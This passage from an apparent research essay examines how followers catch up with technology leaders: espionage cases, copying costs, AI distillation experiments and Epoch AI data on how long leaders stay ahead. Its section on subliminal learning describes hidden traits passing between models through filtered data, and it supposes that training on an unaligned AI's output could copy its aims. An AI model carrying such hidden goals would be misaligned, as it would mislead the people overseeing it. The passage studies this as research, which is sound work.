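where *r* is the interest rate, *G* is the extra profit from taking the lead, and *β* measures how expensive research is. Imitation enters the equation in the same way as interest: a firm that may soon lose its lead cares less about the later profits from it. An industry's technology advances at an average rate of 2*x* multiplied by the proportion of time for which its firms are level.

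The table shows the solutions to these equations for the profits in the example, with the 3% interest rate and the research-cost parameter of 0.8 that Aghion and colleagues used in their main calculations.

| *h* | Average time to catch up by imitation alone | Research effort of each level firm | Proportion of time level | Advances per industry per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.26 | 22% | 0.57 |
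| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.87 | 36% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.62 | 52% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.38 | 74% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 0.16 | 94% | 0.31 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and the best value of *h* depends on the assumed profits and costs. But they show why faster imitation first speeds up progress and then slows it down. Moving from no imitation to a one-year lag halves research effort but more than doubles the time the firms spend level. With a ten-week lag, the firms are almost always level, so faster imitation can't add much competition. It still reduces the reward for innovating, and progress approaches zero as imitation becomes instantaneous.

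Aghion and colleagues found the same rise and fall in most cases when they allowed larger leads. The exceptions were industries in which customers see the two products as almost perfect substitutes and innovations aren't extremely large. When the products were perfect substitutes, even a little imitation slowed progress. If customers come to treat rival AI models as interchangeable, AI may be closer to these exceptions.

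The leader in this model can't do much to avoid being copied. Aghion and colleagues also considered a version in which followers learn by examining a product, so a leader can keep its latest innovation off the market. Some leaders did this, but never when that innovation put them only one step ahead. The main conclusions didn't change. In another version, catching up was harder for followers that were further behind. Leaders did more research because a larger lead protected them better, followers did less, and firms spent less time level with each other. A little imitation was then more likely to speed up progress because it offset this reduction in time spent level.

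The model assumes that each industry has exactly two firms and that no newcomer can enter. A follower can catch up with the leader by imitating it, but cannot overtake it that way. Imitation takes no time or money in the model, whereas real imitators spend both. The model measures only how fast technology advances and leaves out safety work, so it cannot show whether firms would neglect safety when a rival catches up.

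## How fast firms and states have copied rival technology

In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Schwartz and Wagner published the first measurements of how much time and money imitators spend. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they collected data from major firms in the north-eastern United States on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the firm that had introduced the product estimated how much time and money an imitator would need. The study covered only legal imitation.

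On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. These costs include research, prototypes, plant and equipment, and starting production and marketing.

The cost of copying varied a lot between products. For about half of them, it was either less than 40% or more than 90% of the innovator's cost. For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, even though the copy was no better than the original. Often the innovator had better know-how, built up by developing and making related products. Patents don't disclose this kind of knowledge, and rivals could not easily get it elsewhere.

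Patents gave limited protection. Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The figure was about 7% for electronics and machinery but about 30% for prescription drugs, because rivals can often work out what a drug contains quickly and cheaply. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products cheaper to copy, because the application would have revealed the innovator's secrets.

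Mansfield measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research, so the lag between the original product and the imitation also depends on how soon the imitator starts. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, he found that rivals generally learn of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and that details of how the product or process works generally leak out within about a year.

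These leaks can shorten the lag considerably. Suppose a firm takes four years to research and launch a product, and decides after the first year to go ahead with development. A rival that starts copying at launch and needs 2.8 years will be 2.8 years behind. If it hears of the decision 12 to 18 months after it is made and starts at once, it will be only 10 to 16 months behind. The real lag would probably be longer, because a rival that starts so early can't examine the finished product and may need more time than the average imitator.

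Building on a rival's work seems to take longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimates that the delay before firms cite each other's work is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Part of that delay is the time it takes to write up and publish the later work.

### Doing research in order to copy

According to Eric von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), engineers often can't look up the knowledge they need because much of it is very specialised and unpublished. They have to develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and the people most likely to know it often work for competitors.

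Engineers who get an answer still have to understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. A firm's own research therefore helps it use other people's discoveries as well as create new products. For example, a company that has trained large AI models can read a rival's paper and guess which details are missing, while a company without that experience may not notice that anything is missing.

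In the model by Aghion and colleagues, copying costs nothing, so a firm that expects rivals to copy it has less reason to innovate. But if firms have to do research before they can copy, the prospect of learning from rivals gives them a reason to do more research. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that neglects a fast-moving field may be unable to return to it. Without recent experience, the firm can't tell which new discoveries matter, so it doesn't invest in them and falls further behind.

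### East Germany's stolen technology

During the Cold War, Western export controls stopped East Germany from buying many advanced products. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, recruited informants in West German firms and universities to get the technology anyway. Most informants were salaried employees, often mid-level engineers. A surviving Stasi database lists 189,725 pieces of information that its foreign sources supplied between 1970 and 1989, about 26 a day.

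Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to estimate what the spying was worth. They studied total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Their 2017 working paper explains the method:

1. They used the keywords in the database to match each piece of information to one or more industries.
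2. They calculated the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each industry.
3. They tested whether the gap narrowed more in industries that had received more stolen information, after allowing for research spending on both sides and the size of the gap at the start.

The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were going to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period. They also looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. The stolen information had no effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany received it.

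In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. For example, an industry that was 40% as productive as its Western counterpart would have been about 35% as productive. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit. The benefit was larger in industries that were closer to the West German level, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a copier needs knowledge of its own.

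The working paper also reports that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. Patents may exaggerate this effect, because engineers who adapt stolen technology can do a lot of work they can't patent. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already argued from Stasi files that the programme failed because the secrecy required for high-tech espionage conflicted with the openness required for scientific progress. She thought East German innovation suffered as more money went into stealing technology. Glitz and Meyersson found some support for this but still considered the programme a success. It slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West, most of all in electronics, where they estimated that the gap in 1989 would otherwise have been about a third wider. But East German industry was still far behind the West after twenty years of spying on this scale.

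### The Soviet atomic bomb

A follower may need to learn that a technology is possible, learn how to make it, and acquire the means to do so. The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful case because the Soviet Union met these needs in different ways.

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 proved that atomic weapons worked, so Soviet leaders no longer had to worry about spending a fortune on something impossible. Spies told them much of what they needed to know to build a bomb. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, who passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design.

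Spies could not supply the plutonium for the Soviet bomb, so the Soviet Union had to find and mine uranium, make very pure graphite, build reactors, and build a plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Uranium was scarce at first, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought that finding more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945 saved about a year.

Soviet physicists also had to check the stolen information, which might have contained mistakes or disinformation. They were quite capable of this, and in 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than the American one they had copied.

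Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway reported estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used this lag, along with several others from history, to consider how far ahead an AI developer might get.

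Britain had better access to the knowledge than the Soviet Union did, since British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked openly at Los Alamos. But it didn't test a bomb until October 1952, more than three years after the Soviets. It had started its weapons programme later and had far less to spend on reactors and factories.

### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become harder to copy over the past century because they have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each added component can interfere with many others, and parts have to fit much more exactly than before. On the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made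 the plane more visible to radar.

As a result, a copier needs much more absorptive capacity, and of a more specific kind. During the First World War, car makers could start producing aircraft engines with the machines and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a very good one within a year. Military aircraft engines now require machine tools more precise than any civilian manufacturer needs.

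A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about how the United States made unusually quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

Gilli and Gilli's other explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't fully write down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one design will be easier to build than another without being able to explain why. The former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that what can't be written down "can hardly be stolen." Even a copier with a complete set of blueprints still lacks this knowledge.

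Even the original maker of a technology can lose the knowledge of how to make it. When the United States needed more of a material called Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it found that it had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

In a large project, knowledge is also spread among many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the newer F-35. A spy or defector from a team of that size can reveal only a small part of what the team knows.

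To test their argument, Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts to copy the best weapon of the time. Germany tried to match HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that was faster than its predecessors and had two to three times their firepower. China tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
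| Copier's experience | Just over ten years of building warships | Mainly Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to the rival's technology | Limited, and often ignored | About 50 terabytes of stolen data, the wreck of an F-117, and former employees of Western firms |
| Result | Comparable ships within three to five years | The J-20, in service from 2017 but still inferior in early 2019 |

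Germany caught up although its navy had neglected the relevant technology. The navy had known about the new type of ship since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. It could then draw on excellent civilian industries, such as Krupp's steelworks. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shots hit, compared with 2.45% of British shots.

China had much better access to its rival's secrets, and it spent about $22 billion developing combat aircraft engines from 2010 to 2015. It still had to equip the J-20 with Russian engines or older, underpowered Chinese ones. The J-20 took about 20 years from the start of the programme to entry into service, roughly as long as the F-22, whereas Mansfield's average imitator needed only 70% of the innovator's time.

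The evidence on cost is weaker. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22. They conclude that copying saved China only 14% to 20%, although these prices imply a saving of 16% to 30%. Aircraft prices also aren't a good measure of what copying saves, because most of the benefit should come from cheaper research and development.

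Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, questioned the comparison between the *Dreadnought* and stealth in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The *Dreadnought* combined technologies that already existed, and Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship before Britain did but built theirs more slowly. Stealth required new research. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel because they also combine existing technologies. China seems to have mastered them better than stealth.

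Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China was behind in more than stealth. A modern fighter also needs excellent engines and software, and even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine aircraft. This helps explain why the J-20 was so difficult to build, but it doesn't rule out Farley's explanation that some modern technologies are much easier to copy than others.

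The two countries also started from different positions. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, though new to building battleships, while China in the late 1990s was much further behind the United States. This may partly explain China's slower progress. Glitz and Meyersson's finding that stolen information was most useful to industries near the frontier is consistent with this explanation.

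A country can gain a great deal of military power from copies that are somewhat worse than the originals, so copying may still have been a good strategy for China even though it didn't match the F-22 quickly. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits absorbed foreign technology with most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities, although it agrees that advanced technology is difficult to copy.

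### How software differs

Software is one of the hardest parts of a fighter aircraft to copy. The F-22 has about 1.7 million lines of code and the F-35 about 5.6 million. Taking an aircraft apart doesn't reveal how its software works, and the code has to match the aircraft's hardware exactly, so someone who stole the F-35's code would also need an F-35 to run it.

The weights of an AI model are easier to use. A copy of the file is identical to the original, so the copier doesn't have to match anybody's manufacturing precision. The copied model can run on chips that many companies already own or can rent.

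Glitz and Meyersson recount how two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China into the Byzantine Empire in the sixth century, probably inside bamboo canes. Because silkworms reproduce, the eggs were enough to start a new silk industry and break the Chinese monopoly. Model weights are even easier to multiply, but a developer that copies them still needs chips and a skilled team to build the next model.

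Advanced chips are like jet engines in that a rival with the plans would still lack the factories and experience to make them. AI teams also have tacit knowledge, such as what to do when a long training run goes wrong. A follower can hire some of a leader's staff, but it can't copy the whole team the way it can copy a file.

How much this matters depends on the form the important secrets take. If a better training method is an idea that one person can explain in an afternoon, one new employee may be enough to pass it on. If it consists of thousands of small adjustments by hundreds of people, AI development is more like building the F-35. East Germany's experience suggests that a few good secrets can be worth more than many ordinary ones.

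Trial and error should also be easier with software. A developer can often test an idea on a small model before paying for a large one, and a failed experiment doesn't destroy an engine or kill a pilot. Rivals can also measure what a public model does on the day it is released, whereas Mansfield's firms had to wait a year or more for news to leak.

A copied model loses its value sooner than a copied weapon. The J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22 and was still useful, because fighters stay in service for decades. An AI developer that took 12 years to copy a frontier model would have an obsolete product.

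## Experiments in training one AI model on another's output

Researchers can test distillation directly by training a student on a teacher's output and comparing the two. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They collected 59,029 questions, many of them mathematical, and sent each one to Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model.
2. They saved the model's answers, along with the reasoning it wrote before each answer.
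3. They filtered the results. They discarded failed and badly formatted replies, as well as questions that smaller models could already answer, and ended up with 1,000 questions from 50 subjects.
4. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, to produce the same reasoning and answers. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

### What the student learns to match

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the follower can see these probabilities, it can train the student to match them.

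In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean pointed out that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model that learns only the label "BMW" misses this information about which things resemble each other.

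These probabilities are often so small that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore made them more even by dividing the scores by a "temperature", *T*. If *z*ᵢ is the teacher's score for option *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1 the teacher gives 99% to the BMW, 0.99% to the garbage truck and 0.01% to the carrot. At a temperature of 4, these become about 71%, 22% and 7%. The student computes its own probabilities, *q*ᵢ, at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

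−*T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The factor *T*² keeps a higher temperature from weakening the training signal. If the correct answers are known, the trainer can add the usual loss for getting them wrong.

Hinton and colleagues used a large network's output to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test. The small one made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network this way. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected its tendency to choose "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

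Companies that sell access to a closed model often return only text. Kim and Rush developed a method that needs nothing more, originally for machine translation, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability *p* for every text *y* that the teacher might write in reply to a prompt *x*, by minimising

−Σ_*y* *p*(*y*|*x*) log *q*(*y*|*x*).

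There are too many possible texts to sum over. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) explains that the usual shortcut is to keep only the teacher's most probable text, *ŷ*, which leaves −log *q*(*ŷ*|*x*). A follower that buys access to a model trains on whatever answers it gets. The calculation is then the same as in ordinary training, except that the text comes from the teacher instead of from people.

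A follower learns less per query from text than from probabilities. In the car example, a follower that saw only the teacher's answers would need about 10,000 queries to see "carrot" once.

### Style without ability

By 2023, several groups had trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some claimed that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT itself. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. They trained these models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They also made a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in the Natural Questions test.

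At first the students looked very good. Paid raters who compared answers without knowing their source judged about 70% of the best student's to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the students trained on general conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The scores on Natural Questions show how much the type of data mattered:

| Training data | 7-billion-weight model | 13-billion-weight model |
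|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger student, while the general data widened it.

The raters had been impressed by style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question used one 83% of the time. The student had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters who didn't know the subject could easily miss the mistakes.

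Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a small amount of imitation mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. They thought a developer with a better base model could keep its advantage, but that if two developers had equally good base models, one could easily copy the other's behaviour. They acknowledged that better data collection, or methods other than simple imitation, might change the results.

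### Copying the reasoning as well as the answer

Later student models learned from much longer examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many solutions and makes the successful ones more likely. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning in which it checks its work and tries other approaches. DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller open models on them.

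It also trained a model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and compared it with a model made by distilling R1 into the same base model. The table gives the percentage of problems each solved on the first attempt.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
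| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Copying worked better than independent discovery on every test. The distilled model closed 78% of the gap between the independently trained model and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on the science test, which requires more specialist knowledge.

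The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which has 671 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised an early version's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it produced no meaningful improvement in DeepSeek's first attempts with much smaller models. Somebody therefore had to find the reasoning methods with a large model before a small one could learn them so cheaply.

The *s1* experiment needed far fewer examples, only 1,000. Qwen solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 after. It solved 17 when Muennighoff and colleagues made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini, the teacher, solved 18. A one-problem difference is weak evidence of which model is better, but the student had clearly closed most of the gap on this test.

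Choosing the examples carefully mattered more than having a lot of them. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for the selected set, and brought no substantial improvement. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave a clearly weaker model. Only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the selected set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process rather than the answers.

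They suspected that Qwen had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training data, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. This would explain why so few examples were enough, and it agrees with Gudibande and colleagues that ability comes from pre-training. The student models of 2025 started from better base models and were trained on worked reasoning, so imitation could bring out more ability.

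It is hard to be sure how much a base model already knows, because a developer may train on a rival's output without meaning to. DeepSeek found that the web pages used to pre-train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-weight model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The model's AIME score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. Reasoning can therefore improve without examples from a reasoning model, though this small model still scored far below the distilled ones.

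*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper on preventing distillation, claims that anyone with access to a frontier model can replicate a substantial part of its ability for a fraction of its training cost. The R1 and Gemini experiments support this for mathematics, and the R1 experiments also support it for programming, but in both sets of experiments the follower started with a strong base model. A rival with a comparable base model may quickly catch up with a leader that is ahead because of better post-training, but a few thousand examples are unlikely to be enough if the lead comes from better pre-training.

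Followers also don't depend on a particular leader. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the next version of *s1* replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore protects its developer less if a competitor publishes reasoning of similar quality.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

A follower can also use distillation during pre-training, so the student learns from a teacher's probabilities instead of directly from human text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when this is worthwhile. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They scored each model by its average loss when predicting the next token of ordinary text, where lower is better.

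They found that a student's loss, *L*ₛ, follows a formula of the form

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *M* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ.

Here *L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N* is the number of weights in the student and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are constants estimated from the experiments. The second part of the formula measures how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher. It shrinks as the student gets bigger or is trained on more data, so a very capable student ends up about as good as its teacher.

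*M* increases as the teacher improves. A better teacher lowers the first part of the formula but is harder to imitate, which raises the second. Beyond some point, the second part rises by more than the first falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, not just on their sizes.

One remedy is to distil in stages. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes methods that train a medium-sized model on the large one and then a small model on the medium one. Each step is easier, but errors can accumulate.

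Distillation helps most when data or compute is limited. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always matches distillation if the student gets enough of either, although larger students need more. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it would do better to spend all its compute on training the student directly.

A follower that uses a rival's model as the teacher does not have to train its own. As a rough illustration, suppose a student has 1 billion weights and learns from 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion weights and was trained on 200 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training the student takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations and running the teacher on the student's data takes 4 × 10²⁰. Training the teacher took 1.2 × 10²², about 23 times as many as the other two together.

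These results suggest that distillation in pre-training helps a follower with few resources more than a rival with nearly as much data and compute as the leader. But the experiments used models that are small by frontier standards, gave students access to the teacher's full probabilities and tested only text prediction. They don't show how much a large developer could gain from another model's reasoning.

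### Distilling agents

Developers increasingly want models to work as agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions, such as running a program, and responding to the results. A training example for an agent is a whole sequence, which *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a task followed by the teacher model's actions and the result returned after each one.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that recordings of the teacher cover only the situations the teacher got into. A student that makes a mistake the teacher never made has no example of how to recover. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

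On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the student generate the output while the teacher scores every token. The student learns what the teacher would have done in the student's situation. According to *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), two recent models, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, used this kind of training with several teachers. The standard method requires the teacher's probabilities, so a follower can use it with an open-weight teacher but not with a closed model that returns only text.

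The same paper questions whether a student's mistakes lead it into situations the teacher can't handle. In its experiments, the teacher took over from the student late in a task, at points where the two disagreed most. In every environment tested, the teacher did better from there than the student had. It could still complete the task, even though its token-by-token scores were a poor guide for the student.

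There is some evidence that a leader can't protect an agent from being copied by hiding its reasoning if its actions are still visible. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions alone, leaving the space for reasoning empty, and then let the students reason as usual during the test. The students learned the teacher's way of handling long tasks. They were already good at reasoning about single problems, so a less capable follower might not get the same benefit.

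*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a capacity gap, in which small students often learn more from the short reasoning of a smaller teacher than from the long reasoning of a strong one. It recommends choosing a teacher to suit the student's ability. The best available model is therefore less valuable to a follower that is far behind. Similarly, the East German industries that gained most from stolen technology were those near the West German level.

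### Students that overtake their teachers

Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to set a rough upper limit on the student's, but other experiments have found exceptions. Some of Busbridge's students did better than small teachers, which Busbridge's formula can't represent because its second part is always positive. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports that, in pre-training, a student can improve by learning from a smaller, less trained teacher if it learns from ordinary text at the same time.

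These students had another source of ability, such as greater size or more data, so not everything they learned had to come from the teacher. More surprisingly, *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation can make a student agent outperform its teacher on multi-step tasks even when the student is smaller and started out weaker.

The paper's explanation is that the teacher's guidance has two opposing effects. It corrects the student's bad decisions, but it also gradually removes good decisions that the teacher would not have made. The first effect is stronger early in training, so the student can combine the teacher's strengths with its own. Later the student becomes more like the teacher and loses some of that advantage. A student whose final score is slightly above the teacher's may therefore have been much better earlier in training. The paper proposes protecting the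 student's successful choices from correction.

To use this method, a developer must be able to tell which choices succeeded. This is relatively easy when the task is to write a program that can be tested, but much harder when it is to choose a research direction or a business strategy. A student model can outperform its teacher on one kind of task without becoming the more capable model overall.

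### Traits that come with the skill

A student model may also pick up traits that the follower didn't want to copy. Some of these are visible in the data. Gudibande's student models produced less toxic text as they learned from more ChatGPT conversations, because they also learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

Other traits can pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it "subliminal learning". *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

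1. Take a model and instruct it to love owls, for example. This is the teacher.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers or chess moves.
3. Remove any reply that refers to owls, even indirectly.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, and test whether it now prefers owls.

A second copy, trained on output from a model with no such instruction, serves as a control.

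The effect depends on the student and teacher sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested pairs with different base models, using two open models, OLMo and Qwen, and preferences for three animals. The table shows how often the student named each animal before and after training.

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teaches Qwen | 2.0% → 1.2% | 10.1% → 5.2% | 8.4% → 2.6% |
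| Qwen teaches OLMo | 1.5% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 13.2% | 11.3% → 6.2% |

The preference weakened in four of the six cases, and the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the traits did not transfer between these models.

The likely reason is that a model uses many of the same weights for numbers and for animals. An instruction to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. This slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can most easily learn to write those numbers by developing a similar pattern, which also makes it fonder of owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation, in which training on one kind of prompt moves the shared weights in the direction of the teacher's earlier training. In a model with different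 weights, the same numbers don't correspond to the same pattern.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher was given. Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait may therefore miss others.

A company that distils a rival's closed model into its own, separately trained base model is probably safe from this effect, though its model may still pick up traits that are visible in the text. The risk is greater for developers who start from the same open-weight model, or who use one version of their own model to train another. Filtering the training data won't reliably protect them, because the traits can pass through examples that contain nothing suspicious.

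If people tried to match an unaligned AI by training their own system on its output, they might copy some of its aims as well as its skill. This is a difficulty for the strategy-stealing assumption that a theorem about strategies doesn't cover. However, preferences for animals are simple traits, and these experiments don't establish that complex long-term goals would also transfer. Christiano's aligned AI would avoid the danger because it looks for an equally good strategy by itself.

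### From a copy to a successor

All these experiments start with a teacher model that has already been trained. They measure how well a student reproduces the teacher's abilities, so they can't show whether a developer that relies on copying could build the next frontier model. DeepSeek made a similar point about its own results, calling distillation economical and effective but saying that going beyond the limits of human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

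The early version of R1 improved without a teacher or any worked examples of reasoning, because DeepSeek had a strong base model, difficult questions with checkable answers, and enough compute for a very large number of attempts. A follower can't get that compute or a strong base model from a few thousand saved answers.

A distilled model might still give a follower a good starting point. DeepSeek trained its distilled models only on examples generated by R1 and expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve them substantially. A follower could then use a little of its compute to copy the leader's current abilities and most of it to develop new ones.

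Researchers could test whether this works by giving two teams the same base model and compute, but letting only one train its model on a stronger model's output. They would then remove access to the stronger model and see which team made faster progress on problems it couldn't solve.

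## How long the leading AI developers stay ahead

Outside the laboratory, a follower has to catch a leader that keeps improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long each leading model stayed ahead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

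GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

Companies can stay ahead longer than their models do, because they often overtake their own leading model. OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for another 98. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the record passed from one company to another, up to a score of 174. Since GPT-4 lost the lead, companies have therefore kept it for a little under three months at a time, on average. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's November newsletter, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

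Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear improvements.

### Open-weight models as followers

Most measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so these measurements also roughly compare the two countries.

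In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for error, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. An open-weight model counted as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

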